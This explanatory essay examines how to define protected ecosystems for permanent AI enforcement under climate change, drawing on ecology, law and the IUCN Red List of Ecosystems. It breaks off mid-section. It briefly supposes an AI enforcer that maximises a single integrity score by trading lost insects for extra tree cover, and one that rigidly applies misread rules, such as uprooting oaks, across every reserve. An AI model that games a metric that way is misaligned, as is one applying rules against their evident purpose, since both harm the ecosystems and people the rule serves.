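# Defining protected ecosystems for permanent enforcement by AI in a changing climate

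## What a permanent habitat rule must specify

An ecosystem is a community of living things together with the soil, water and climate it depends on. Governments mostly protect ecosystems by drawing a legal boundary around an area and restricting what people may do inside it. This works as long as the species inside stay there, but in a warming climate many undergo range shifts, meaning that the area where they live moves, usually towards the poles, uphill or into deeper water. According to *Ecosystem-Level Conservation*, a chapter of a Canadian textbook from Open Education Alberta, 2°C of warming corresponds to a climb of only a few hundred metres in mountains, but may displace ecosystems several hundred kilometres northward on flat land. A reserve on a plain can therefore keep its boundary and lose most of the species people created it to protect.

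The problem is harder if the protection should last forever. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors released in July 2026, contains an extreme case. It describes a world that delays superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. By 2036 that world has three kinds of territory: industrial zones of strip mines and robot factories, dense residential towers called arcologies, and "Historic & Nature Preserves", which cover the other 99% of the world. Yosemite, Paris and New York look "basically the same as they did in 2025, or 1995 for that matter", with a lot more tourists. Rodriguez and Cox, in their introduction to an interview about the scenario, say the economy roughly doubles every year. The AI Futures Project offers the plan as a recommendation and its effects as predictions, so the preserves are presumably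 a prediction.

Suppose an enforcing AI, meaning an AI system with the authority and means to detect and stop breaches of a habitat rule, had to keep Yosemite looking as it did in 2025. It could count the trees and stop anyone from felling them, but it couldn't stop a drought from killing them, which would change the look of the valley about as much as felling would. The rule would therefore have to specify whether the AI must forbid certain human acts or deliver a certain result, and in the second case whether it should water, thin, burn and replant indefinitely. The rule would also have to specify a baseline year, because an enforcer comparing tree counts would have to choose between 1995 and 2025, even if the two are interchangeable to a reader picturing Yosemite.

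*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this one passage, mainly because the scenario never explains "what is conserved, in what order, for what purpose", or who does the work. Protected natural areas now cover 18.43% of the globe, by the essay's figure, and the world is struggling to reach 30% by 2030. The essay considers two routes to 99%. In the first, people simply leave for the arcologies, buildings rot, paths disappear and wildlife populations go unmanaged, which produces a mass rewilding of no obvious value to anyone. In the second, someone negotiates the preserves, which may be as large a job as the rest of the plan, and the essay's author knows of no organisation suited to it. The author doesn't blame the scenario's writers for lacking answers, but wants people to work them out before 2036.

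The missing purpose matters most for a rule. In the discussion under the essay, its author lists some candidates: tourism, ecosystem services such as clean air, existence value (the worth of something simply existing) and option value (keeping something because it may prove useful later). Each would lead to a different rule. Tourism needs scenery and paths. Clean air needs trees, but the species hardly matters. Existence value may attach to one particular species, while option value favours keeping as many species as possible. One reader replies that people stay vague on purpose, because these values overlap and because conservation has historically needed strange compromises to build a coalition. That's a plausible account of how conservation wins support, but such vagueness is awkward in an instruction to a machine, because it leaves whoever applies the instruction to choose among the purposes.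 When the thread turns to who would maintain all this land, the answer given is "more AI". That may well solve the labour problem, but the rule would still have to state what the labour is for.

### The parts of a rule, and how they go stale

A habitat rule has six parts, whether or not its drafters wrote them all down:

- the protected object, which is the thing that must persist;
- the boundary, which fixes where the rule applies;
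- the baseline, the past date or state against which the enforcer measures change;
- the threshold of breach, or how much change counts as a violation;
- the exemptions, which list what people may do anyway;
- the revision procedure, which settles who may alter the other five parts, and how.

In an invented example, a country sets aside a low granite plateau in 2030 for the hill pine, a tree that lives about 300 years and whose seeds germinate only after a long cold winter. The statute forbids anyone to reduce the pine forest inside a mapped line below its 2030 extent, and a loss of more than 5% of the canopy is a breach. Wardens may cut firebreaks and remove non-native plants. Only the national assembly may amend the text, by a two-thirds vote. By 2080 the old trees are still alive, but no new seedlings appear because the winters have become too mild for the seeds to germinate.

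A pine forest that has stopped reproducing still looks healthy for some decades. When an old pine dies, its neighbours' crowns spread into the gap, so aerial photographs show a full canopy and an enforcer that measures canopy finds no problem. Once the last pines die, "the pine forest" no longer refers to anything, and a developer can argue that the statute has nothing left to protect.

Suppose birds have meanwhile carried seed to hills 150 kilometres north, where the winters are still cold enough. The young pines there are outside the boundary, so anyone may bulldoze them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service faced a similar problem when it tried to protect land that the endangered dusky gopher frog did not occupy but that people could later make habitable for it. The Supreme Court rejected the approach in 2018. *The Tyranny of Baselines* (Owley, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2024) interprets the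 ruling as constraining any agency that wants to plan for future conditions.

The baseline becomes a target that nobody can hit. Ruhl and Salzman (2011), in *Gaming the Past*, argue that historic baselines fit climate adaptation badly because the goal there is "resetting the clock, not turning it back". Owley and colleagues think that in a world 4°C warmer, adhering to baselines is simply meaningless. They also show how deep the habit goes. A conservation easement, an agreement that restricts development on a piece of land, typically keeps the land in its current undeveloped state. The US policy of "no net loss" of wetlands implies that the country now has the right amount of wetland. They do grant that a baseline can be a useful descriptive marker, for instance for measuring how fast an environment is changing, and that use survives in the pine reserve: the 2030 survey still shows how much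 the plateau has changed, even after it stops being a sensible goal. (Which date to choose is a dispute of its own.)

The drafters set the 5% threshold with loggers in mind. By 2120 so many old pines have died that the surviving crowns no longer close the gaps, and canopy loss passes 5% without any logging. The enforcer can then search for a culprit when there is none, or it can start to discount canopy loss, which would let someone log slowly and pass the losses off as natural deaths. Better instruments can also make a threshold too strict. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) mentions a US ban on food additives that "induce cancer". The Food and Drug Administration struggled to apply it after scientific advances revealed at least a minimal risk in many popular additives. Similarly, an enforcing AI with very fine sensors could find that almost anything does minimal harm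 to a forest.

In this example, the exemption for removing non-native plants probably does the most damage. The drafters were thinking of garden escapes. By 2120, oaks from warmer country have reached the plateau by themselves, and they are the only trees that could still form a forest there. The exemption allows wardens to pull them out, and an enforcer with orders to hold the 2030 state has a reason to insist on it. Real law has trouble with such arrivals too. Under Canada's Species at Risk Act, a species that extends its range into the country without human help must have been present for at least 50 years before it qualifies for recognition. An Open Education Alberta textbook gives the example of buffalograss, which is widespread on the US Great Plains and rare in Canada, and predicts that it will fill dry grassland niches that existing Canadian species suit poorly. The textbook recommends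 accepting such movements as a natural response to warming. It also cautions that listing every newcomer as threatened would be a mistake, because the first populations at the edge of a moving range are inherently unstable.

These problems would be tolerable if someone corrected the text in time, but the assembly may never reach the two-thirds vote needed to amend it. Freeman and Spence noted in 2014 that the US Congress had not passed a major environmental statute in nearly 25 years. Over 300 years the assembly may disappear, and then no one could lawfully amend the statute.

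### Why machine enforcement sharpens the problem

Human institutions do cope with stale rules, often without changing the text. The Environmental Protection Agency applied the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases when Congress had left the agency's authority under the act unchanged for over twenty years. Freeman and Spence use this case to show that agencies sometimes widen their powers when they interpret old laws and sometimes deliberately narrow them, considering how the courts and their political overseers might respond. Hirsch found that, after extreme years such as 2015, people who restore salmon habitat in the Columbia River Basin no longer set their baselines from past conditions alone. They use trained judgement to set "anticipatory baselines" that include expected future conditions. A warden on the pine plateau would very likely have stopped pulling up oaks long before anyone amended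 the statute.

Software that applies a text has this kind of slack only if someone builds it in, and programmers may disagree about how much to include. Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson ran an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer separately wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. Robohub reported that even a rule this simple required unexpected consideration. The phrase "the pine forest" lacks even the number and unit that a speed limit has.

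AI systems that follow rules in ordinary language have the same gap as conventional code. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that legal systems confront ambiguity both when they write rules and when they apply them, while the usual methods of aligning AI have no mechanism for either. The paper tests two remedies: giving the model interpretive strategies based on the canons judges use, and rewriting the rules repeatedly until models apply them more consistently. Both showed initial promise. But a habitat rule must also be interpreted correctly, and every copy of an AI could wrongly conclude that the oaks must be removed.

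That agreement is what makes the stakes higher than with people. A bad reading by one warden affects one reserve, until the warden retires or a court steps in. An enforcing AI could apply the same bad reading in every reserve at once and go on doing so for centuries. (Whether any institution could last that long is a separate question. The pine statute went wrong after 50 years.)

Still, quiet adjustment is also how protections erode, and lawyers have argued for decades over whom to trust with it. Guido Calabresi, a judge who wrote an influential book on outdated statutes, doubted that agency officials had the training or independence to declare a law obsolete. Freeman and Spence think agencies are better suited to the task than courts. A government that wanted permanent protection might choose an AI enforcer because it would not relax the rules when a mining company was doing well. The drafters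 must give the enforcer enough freedom to depart from the text that it doesn't protect the wrong thing, but not so much that it may end up protecting nothing.

### Eight definitions and four tests

Much of the trouble on the plateau comes from defining the protected object, because the baseline and the threshold only make sense once it is clear what they measure. Drafters can define the object in at least eight ways.

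| Definition by | What must persist | On the pine plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Whatever lies inside a fixed line | The land inside the 2030 boundary |
| Historical state | A likeness to a past or reconstructed condition | The forest as surveyors found it in 2030 |
| Species list | Named species | The hill pine and the species recorded with it |
| Ecosystem type | A class of ecosystem with shared defining features | Cold-winter conifer forest |
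| Function | What the ecosystem does | So much carbon stored, so much water held |
| Physical setting | Landform, rock and soil | The granite plateau, whatever grows on it |
| Natural process | Ecological change without human interference | Fire, seed dispersal and succession |
| Delegated judgement | Whatever a named body decides | The forest as its trustees define it |

This ordering is specific to this comparison and is not a standard classification. The categories overlap, and real rules mix them. The pine statute, for example, combined a place, a historical state and a species.

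Some of the eight are meant to avoid the problem of moving species altogether. Open Education Alberta favours choosing reserves by physical setting, which protects the "arenas" of biological diversity while the "actors", the species, come and go. Modelling suggests that this should keep the broad range of ecosystems represented, provided species can move between reserves without too much restriction. But the arenas are hard to identify. Landforms blend into each other, and someone must choose a scale. The textbook's method also selects physical features by their ecological effects, so the choice of arenas depends on living things again.

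Defining an ecosystem by its function has a similar appeal, because the rule would never need a new reference state, the condition the ecosystem is supposed to resemble. The textbook opposes using function as the sole basis for protecting biodiversity: "We achieve robustness at the expense of clarity." A rare species could disappear without the loss showing up in any available measure of function. On the plateau, a timber plantation might store as much carbon as the pines did.

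As for natural process, the textbook aims for ecosystems to change with the climate as they would if people had not disturbed them. It proposes monitoring large, relatively undisturbed areas to learn how that happens, and updating the baseline as they change. This depends on having such areas, and many Canadian regions have significant gaps.

Four tests, also chosen for this comparison, make the definitions easier to weigh against each other:

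1. Does the definition still apply after species move?
2. Can an enforcer check it by measurement?
3. Does it still forbid destruction?
4. Does it say who may revise it?

The tests conflict, and the strongest conflict is between applying after species move and forbidding destruction. A rule that protected only the granite plateau would still apply after any change of climate, but it might allow a car park to be built there, because the granite would remain in place. A species list forbids destruction quite precisely until the species leave, after which it no longer protects the site.

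The possible rules also differ in how easily an enforcer can check them. Satellites can check a boundary easily, and surveyors can check a species list with more effort. "Natural process" is much harder to check, because the enforcer has to compare the plateau with one that people never touched, and there may be no such place. If the rule delegates judgement to trustees, an enforcer can verify that they reached a decision, but not whether it was a good one.

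Delegated judgement names a reviser from the start, and drafters can add one to any of the other seven approaches with an extra clause. But that clause gives anyone who wants the land an obvious way to try to weaken the rule, so the drafters would also have to decide which parts of the rule the revisers may never change.

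## Conceptual work on when an ecosystem stays the same

All eight definitions need a way to distinguish an ecosystem that has changed from one that has been replaced. When oaks replace the pines on the plateau, a botanist could describe the result as the same forest with different trees or as a new forest, and the survey data would fit either description. Ecologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether anything in nature supports one description over the other.

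### Clements, Gleason and Tansley

The American botanist Frederic Clements thought a plant community could keep its identity while its individual plants died and were replaced. His *Plant Succession* (1916) compares the community to an organism, which starts on bare ground, passes through predictable stages and matures into a "climax" that depends on the regional climate. An organism stays the same individual as its cells are replaced, and on this view a forest can burn down and still be the same forest, because it will grow back to the same climax. But once the plateau has lost its cold winters, Clements's theory predicts a different climax, and presumably a different organism. So even the view most favorable to a fixed identity supports the pine statute only while the climate stays the same.

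Henry Gleason, another American botanist, denied that a plant community is an organism. He argued in 1926 that each plant species grows wherever its seeds happen to arrive and the conditions suit it, and that a community is what people see where many such species overlap.

Suppose Gleason is right and ten plant species grow on the plateau in 2030. By 2130 three of them still grow there, four have moved to the northern hills, where they live among species they never met before, and three have died out. Someone who identifies the community with its site will look for it on the plateau. Someone who follows the largest surviving group will look in the north, and someone who requires at least half the species to be together will conclude that it no longer exists. These people can agree on every fact about every plant. They disagree only about which facts the word "community" should track, and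 the drafters of a rule have to choose. (The choice can still be better or worse. A rule meant to save rare plants has a reason to follow the four species north, while a rule meant to hold soil on a slope does not.)

This follows even if Gleason was partly wrong. Plants depend on pollinators, on the animals that spread their seeds and on fungi around their roots, and some of these partners may have to move together or not at all. The stronger these ties are, the fewer sensible ways there are to draw the line. But warming may loosen them. Rowland, Nicholson and colleagues, in *Assessing risk of ecosystem collapse in a changing climate*, expect that when species follow a suitable climate, their relations with other species will change, and that competitors will limit how far some of them can shift.

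The British botanist Arthur Tansley introduced the word "ecosystem" in 1935, partly to replace talk of communities as organisms. He added the physical environment to the living community and treated the two as one system. He also recognised that ecologists partly create such systems by mentally separating them from their surroundings. *Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* (Keith, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) identifies four elements in the concept: a set of organisms, their non-living surroundings, the interactions within and between these, and the physical space in which they occur.

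In a stable climate, the four elements mostly stay together, so nobody has to rank them. On the plateau, the space and the granite remain while the cold winters and the pines disappear, along with the interactions between pines, birds and cold soil. Tansley's concept lists the ingredients of an ecosystem but doesn't specify how much each may change before the ecosystem becomes a different one.

The German ecologist Kurt Jax tried to make that missing decision explicit. In a 1998 paper with Clive Jones and Steward Pickett, Jax argued that nobody can tell whether an ecological unit has stayed the same before specifying what the unit is. A 2006 review by Jax sorts the many competing definitions with four questions:

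- Does the unit consist of organisms that occur together, or of organisms that interact?
- Does a place or a process fix its boundary?
- How closely must its parts be connected?
- Is it a real thing, or an abstraction that an observer finds useful?

The pine statute defined only the forest's boundary, as a line on a map. If it had also defined the forest as a set of interactions, including the one between cold winters and germinating seeds, the forest would already have failed part of that definition in 2080, while its canopy was still full. No answer to Jax's questions is correct for every purpose, but if a statute leaves them unanswered, the AI enforcing it will have to supply its own answers.

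### How the Red List of Ecosystems defines collapse

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and private organisations, has turned such answers into a standard. Its Red List of Ecosystems estimates how close each ecosystem type is to collapse, much as its Red List of Threatened Species estimates the risk of extinction. IUCN's council adopted the method in May 2014, and Rowland and colleagues count more than 4,000 ecosystem types assessed with it since then.

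Assessors first describe the ecosystem type under Tansley's four elements. For the living part, they list only the "characteristic native biota", the organisms that distinguish this type from others or are important to how it functions, as reef-building corals are. They leave out uncommon species that contribute little to the system, so a rare orchid could disappear from the pine plateau without bringing the forest any closer to collapse.

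An ecosystem type has collapsed when it has lost its defining features everywhere it occurred and no longer sustains its characteristic biota. A different ecosystem then replaces it. Keith, Ferrer-Paris and colleagues, in *Guidelines for the application of IUCN Red List of Ecosystems*, require assessors to be more than 99% certain before they list a type as collapsed. If the loss has happened in only some places, those places have "locally collapsed" and the type survives. The distinction matters for a rule about one reserve, because the reserve could lose everything its founders cared about while the type remained common elsewhere.

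The Aral Sea in Central Asia shows that a lake's ecosystem can collapse long before the lake dries up. Until 1960 it was a slightly salty lake with 20 species of freshwater fish, over 150 species of invertebrates, and reed beds full of waterbirds. Then farmers took so much water from its two rivers that it shrank and its salinity rose tenfold by 2005. Keith and colleagues date the collapse to between 1976 and 1989, when most of the animals disappeared. By their figures, the sea still had between 59% and 83% of its former surface area at that time. An enforcer ordered to prevent the Aral Sea from drying up would still have had a lot of water to protect after almost all of the original ecosystem was gone.

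The Red List uses five criteria, and an ecosystem type receives its worst rating on any of them. The table gives simplified thresholds for the lowest and highest of the three threatened categories.

| Criterion | Symptom | Vulnerable | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The type loses area over 50 years | At least 30% | At least 80% |
| B | The type occupies a small region and is declining or under threat | At most 50,000 km² | At most 2,000 km² |
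| C | Its physical environment degrades over 50 years | At least 30% severity across at least 80% of its area | At least 80% severity across at least 80% of its area |
| D | Its biological processes break down over 50 years | As for C | As for C |
| E | A model predicts collapse | At least 10% probability within 100 years | At least 50% probability within 50 years |

Criterion D would have helped on the pine plateau. Under the guidelines, one sign of collapse is that organisms with key roles are "greatly reduced in abundance and lose the ability to recruit", meaning to produce new adults. In 2080 the pines are still abundant, so the forest hasn't collapsed, but an assessor who counted seedlings could already record a severe decline under D.

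Criteria C and D have to compare very different kinds of damage, such as salt in a lake and missing seedlings in a forest. They do this with relative severity, which measures how far a variable has moved from its starting value towards the value at which the ecosystem would collapse:

relative severity = 100 × (initial value − present value) ÷ (initial value − collapse value)

(If the danger is a rise in the variable, as with salinity, both differences are reversed.) A result of 50% means the ecosystem has gone halfway to collapse on that variable.

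The guidelines illustrate this with the Gonakier forests on the floodplain of the Senegal River, which need regular floods. The river's average yearly peak fell from 712 cm in 1904–1953 to 619 cm in 1954–2003. Trees died at extreme rates between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, when the peaks were lowest, at around 473 cm. The assessors therefore placed collapse at a 50-year average peak of between 450 and 500 cm. The fall of 93 cm is 35% of the way to collapse if the threshold is 450 cm, and 44% if it is 500 cm. Because the change affected the whole forest, the ecosystem type counted as Vulnerable.

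Most of the judgement lies in choosing the collapse value. If the assessors had set it at 400 cm, the same river data would have given just under 30%, and the forest would not have qualified as threatened under this criterion. At 550 cm, the result would have been 57%, enough for Endangered. The Gonakier assessors could use dying trees as a guide, but an enforcing AI would often have to set the value for an ecosystem that nobody has seen collapse, and then perhaps apply it for centuries. Rowland and colleagues warn that thresholds based on current knowledge may become wrong as species adapt. For example, corals with heat-tolerant algae have become more common on some reefs that have already warmed, so a temperature that would kill a reef today may not kill a future one.

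Unlike collapse, which is an endpoint, "integrity" comes in degrees. The guidelines define it as how closely an ecosystem's present composition, structure and function resemble those of its reference states. Assessors should derive these states from several samples of the same ecosystem type with minimal exposure to threats such as farming, logging and invasive species, and can fill gaps with models and historical information (the suggested reference date is 1750). This works well for detecting a logged forest among unlogged ones, but less well for detecting damage from warming, which affects the unlogged forests too. The enforcer must then either update the reference as those forests change, and stop registering the damage that warming does to all of them, or keep it fixed and face the problems with historical baselines.

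Keith and colleagues advise against combining variables into a single index in Red List assessments, because a gain in one variable can hide a loss in another. An AI enforcer instructed to maximise a single integrity score could offset the loss of insects with extra tree cover.

### Are the units too arbitrary?

While IUCN was still considering the method, Boitani, Mace and Rondinini (2015) argued in *Challenging the Scientific Foundations for an IUCN Red List of Ecosystems* that species are relatively well-described units, whereas ecologists have no consistent way to classify ecosystems. If that's right, two competent assessors can divide the same hills into different ecosystem types and reach different verdicts about what is endangered. Boitani and colleagues also denied that collapse is analogous to extinction, found no scientific basis for the criteria and thresholds, and expected ambiguous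 interpretations and uncertain outcomes. Their criticism carried some weight because Georgina Mace had led the design of the criteria for the species list.

Keith and colleagues, who designed the method, had already conceded part of this in 2013. They pointed out that species also have vague boundaries, because species hybridise and taxonomists keep redrawing them, but accepted that the vagueness is probably greater for ecosystems. To deal with it, they defined collapse as a range of values instead of a single point, as in the Senegal example. Keith and co-authors replied directly in *The IUCN red list of ecosystems* (2015) that the species list also had "rudimentary beginnings" and became reliable through 50 years of trial and adjustment, and that the new method outperformed the alternatives for similar tasks.

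Boitani and colleagues seem to have been largely right about the thresholds. IUCN acknowledges in its current guidelines that theory offers little help in choosing absolute values. It spaced the thresholds of 30%, 50% and 80% decline fairly evenly to sort ecosystems into informative groups, and they match the thresholds for species. That is a reasonable way to rank ecosystems, but it may be too weak a basis for prosecuting someone who causes a 31% decline.

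The reply about trial and adjustment is convincing for a Red List, which people revise as they learn and which forbids nothing by itself. It's much less reassuring for a permanent rule. Fifty years of adjustment require somebody with the authority to adjust, and landowners and developers who accept that the protected units may change. If an AI were given the 2015 version and nobody could revise it, the AI would go on enforcing the rudimentary beginnings permanently.

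The complaint about classification has a better answer now than in 2015, because IUCN has since adopted a single global classification of ecosystems.

### The six levels of the Global Ecosystem Typology

Keith, Ferrer-Paris and colleagues (2022), in *A function-based typology for Earth's ecosystems*, reviewed 23 global classifications and found none that explicitly represented both how ecosystems function and which species live in them. Their Global Ecosystem Typology has six levels. The upper three group ecosystems by function, and the lower three divide those groups by the species present.

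Level 1 of the typology consists of five realms, such as land and sea. Level 2 divides these into 25 functional biomes, and level 3 divides the biomes into 110 ecosystem functional groups. Ecosystems in the same functional group share a set of drivers, the forces that determine which organisms can live there and how the system works. The typology recognises five kinds of driver: resources such as water and nutrients, background conditions such as temperature, disturbances such as fire, interactions among organisms, and human activity. Two forests on different continents may have no tree species in common and still belong to the same group, because similar drivers have shaped them in similar ways.

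Level 4 divides a functional group along ecoregion borders, which are a rough proxy for differences in species. Level 5 consists of global ecosystem types, which function similarly but differ substantially in composition. Level 6 contains the finer units from countries' existing classifications.

The designers put function at the top of the hierarchy partly because it changes less. Species assemblages shift and taxonomists revise species names, so a hierarchy with composition at the top would need frequent rebuilding. This is a strong argument for using the upper levels in a rule that should last centuries. But IUCN doesn't assess collapse at the upper three levels, the ones most likely to survive climate change, because its guidelines treat them as too broad for assessing risk. The Red List criteria apply only to levels 4 to 6.

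A hypothetical beech forest on a hill in central Europe illustrates the conflict. Summers become drier, the beeches die, and by 2100 deciduous oaks have replaced them. By 2200 drought and repeated fires have killed the oaks too, and the hill is natural grassland.

| Level | The hill at the start | Beech becomes oak | Oak becomes grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Realm | Land | Same | Same |
| 2. Functional biome | Temperate and boreal forests | Same | Different |
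| 3. Functional group | Deciduous temperate forest | Same | Different |
| 4. Regional subgroup | Deciduous temperate forest of this ecoregion | Same | Local collapse |
| 5. Global ecosystem type | Central European beech forest | Probably local collapse | Local collapse |
| 6. Sub-global type | A national class, such as beech forest on limestone | Local collapse | Local collapse |

At level 1, the hill would count as collapsed only if the sea covered it. At levels 2 and 3, the change from beech to oak doesn't affect the hill's classification, but losing the trees moves it into a different biome and functional group. The Red List wouldn't call this collapse, but a rule could. If the new trees had been evergreen oaks adapted to frequent fire, the functional group might already have changed in 2100.

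Level 4 belongs to the half of the typology that deals with composition, yet replacing every beech on a hill with an oak would not change the hill's level 4 classification, because it would still be deciduous forest in the same ecoregion. Level 4 is therefore unsuitable for a drafter who wants to protect particular species.

At level 5, whether a beech forest that becomes an oak forest still counts as the same ecosystem depends on who grouped the types. Ecologists build these types by combining similar national units, and someone could reasonably combine beech and oak forests into one broadleaved type. At level 6, some countries' definitions make the answer clearer. China's Red List of forests, for example, groups plant communities by the dominant species in the main vegetation layer, so a beech forest that becomes an oak forest is always a different unit.

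The hill's history could also change the verdict. An assessor who learned that beech and oak had alternated there for thousands of years might treat the oaks as part of the type's natural variability, in which case no collapse occurred in 2100 at any level. The guidelines include a diagram in which the same state counts as collapse under one boundary and as normal variation under another. This is Gleason's problem again, but it is much more manageable here because the assessor has to write down the chosen boundary. Keith and colleagues describe uncertain boundaries as unavoidable when people divide continuous nature into classes, but they think the convenience is worth it.

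A rule written at level 6 would be breached in 2100 with no one to blame, and its enforcer might start pulling up oaks. A rule written at level 3 would permit the oaks and prohibit only the grassland, but it would also permit a good deal of deliberate destruction.

### What a coarse definition lets through

Suppose a functional group consists of a common forest type that covers 9,000 km² and a rare one that covers 1,000 km². A logging company clears all of the rare type, and pasture replaces it. The rare type has collapsed, but the group as a whole has lost only 10% of its area, far below the 30% at which the lowest threatened category begins. The guidelines describe this averaging effect and ask assessors to report any subunits that might have a different status if assessed separately. An enforcer that checked only the group's total area could let developers destroy its rare types one after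 another, as long as the common types were large enough.

Very fine definitions have the opposite fault, because more units fall below the size limits of criterion B and more natural changes look like the loss of an ecosystem. Drafters have no formula for deciding how fine a definition should be.

Coarse definitions can also miss damage inside a forest that keeps its full area. The extent of Mountain Ash forest in south-eastern Australia has not changed over the past 50 years, but Rowland and colleagues report that it is Critically Endangered because it has lost old-growth stands and the hollow trees where its animals nest. Assessors consider the ecosystem collapsed when it averages less than one hollow-bearing tree per hectare. A young forest of the same species would look fine from the air and still perform many functions of a forest.

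That example is relevant to any definition by function. Keith and colleagues concluded that ecosystem functions or services couldn't stand in for biodiversity. Like the Canadian textbook, they noted that species can disappear without any loss of function, because several species often perform the same one. A modest fall in the numbers of one species can also interrupt a service when no species has been lost. An enforcer that tracked function alone would therefore respond too late in some ecosystems and, if the aim was to save species, too early in others.

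The timber plantation on the pine plateau could satisfy a functional rule if the rule defines function by output. A rule that requires set amounts of carbon and clean water is a production target, which a company might meet more cheaply with fast-growing trees in rows.

The typology uses "function" in a richer sense, under which the plantation does not count as the same ecosystem. At levels 2 and 3, Keith and colleagues separate natural ecosystems from human-made ones, which they define as systems that intensive human activity creates and sustains, or that people have modified so heavily that they function very differently. Plantations have their own functional group, in a biome of intensive land use that also includes crops and cities. The classification depends on which drivers shape the system, and a forester's planting, thinning and harvesting are different drivers from fire, shade and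 seed-eating birds. A rule at level 3 would therefore forbid turning the beech hill into a spruce plantation, even though it would permit the change from beech to oak.

This protection depends on correct classification, and a developer could profit from a wrong one. The developer would want the enforcer to accept a damaged natural forest as semi-natural, a category for ecosystems that people have partly transformed. According to the guidelines, this mistake can make a degraded ecosystem appear to be at much lower risk than it is. To prevent it, they require a clear link between the degraded state and undegraded examples that survive in the same landscape. This test is sensible only while an undegraded example survives. Someone could also fell the beeches, plant a natural-looking mix of oaks and leave it alone for a century. By then hardly anyone would be managing the forest, and the case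 for calling it a plantation would be weak.

Because the typology defines ecosystems by their drivers, an enforcing AI might also move the hill out of its functional group by preserving its species. If the AI kept the beeches alive after 2100 by irrigating the hill, shading seedlings and replanting whatever died, the species list would be intact and the rule would be satisfied at level 6. But the forest would then depend on intensive management and turn into something else if the management stopped, which is close to how the typology describes a human-made ecosystem.

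Some maintenance is clearly compatible with protection. Norway's coastal heathland exists because people cleared forest and then burned and grazed the land for several thousand years, and the country's Red List rates it as Endangered mainly because the burning and grazing have largely stopped. The guidelines treat it as semi-natural, and their test is how many of an ecosystem's main defining properties and processes come from human intervention. An AI that burned the undergrowth in Yosemite every few years would probably pass that test, whereas watering every tree would make the forest more like an orchard.

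## What historical and fossil records show about baselines

A protected ecosystem can be defined by its historical state, meaning whatever grew there on a chosen date. This definition is appealing because nobody can alter the past. But an AI that burned undergrowth in Yosemite would still need to be told which past state the fires should preserve, and historical and fossil records are much more useful for finding out what grew somewhere on a given date than for choosing the date.

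### How people forget

In a 1995 essay, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. A species could disappear this way without anyone seeing a large decline. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* gives an example from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, where 73% of the older fishermen who worked with nets from the beach considered one species of shark overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. If the beginners drafted a rule to protect the bay, they would not list the shark as missing.

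In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of the syndrome: generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what older people knew, and personal amnesia, in which people forget changes they lived through. To detect either, researchers need independent data on what happened, because otherwise they can't tell whose memory is wrong. Papworth's team studied hunters in Central Africa and, separately, villagers' knowledge of local birds. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* presented the bird study as evidence that knowledge is lost from one generation to the next.

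In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived environmental change. Older people held higher baselines than younger ones in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%). The same was true of 22 of 23 measures for fish and other natural resources. Only five measures covered biodiversity loss itself, and three of them showed the pattern.

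This broad agreement doesn't show that people forget. Every study compared different age groups at a single point in time, so none followed a population while its baseline fell. Older people have also lived through more change, and would report more of it even if everyone's memory were perfect. They may also misremember. Soga and Gaston couldn't rule this out because most of the studies had no precise record of past conditions. They doubt that it mattered much, though, since nearly all the places really were deteriorating.

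Surveys that compare memories with monitoring data are more informative. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked 330 people about long-term changes in ten British bird species. Older people's answers agreed better with the data, as expected if generational amnesia occurs. For three declining species, older people were also more likely to see a greater need for conservation.

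People can also misremember changes within their own lifetimes, which is known as personal amnesia. For *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people with ties to Germany's Black Forest how 18 common trees and birds had changed since each respondent was 18. Only 34% of the 4,095 answers matched the records, and age made little difference. People noticed declines more reliably than increases, even though some increases were very large (red kites had multiplied about nineteenfold since the 1960s). The sample probably leaned towards people interested in the environment, so the general public may do worse. Someone drafting a habitat rule therefore couldn't rely on memory, even for recent decades.

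The syndrome doesn't appear everywhere. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), a study of British nature reserve managers, found small effects and suggests that the syndrome may matter less in conservation management than people had thought. da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 218 people in two Brazilian communities about medicinal trees and shrubs for *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*. Perceptions of change were fairly stable across age groups, though the researchers had expected old and young to disagree most beside the more degraded forest. The study compared only one community near more degraded forest with one near less degraded forest, so it is weak evidence about degradation. But the result fits Soga and Gaston's 2018 review, which da Silva and colleagues draw on and which identifies declining contact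 with nature as a major cause of the syndrome. People in both communities still used the forest, and many had learned about its plants from others.

### Three dates in the Mackenzie District

Good records can still lead to very different rules. In April 2026 New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment commissioned a review of how to assess ecosystem collapse. *Defining and assessing ecosystem collapse* (Hurst, Bellingham and Peltzer, 2026) uses the Mackenzie District, an inland part of the South Island, as an illustration, so the ratings that follow are not official listings. It compares the current condition of the district's gravel plains with their condition at three earlier dates.

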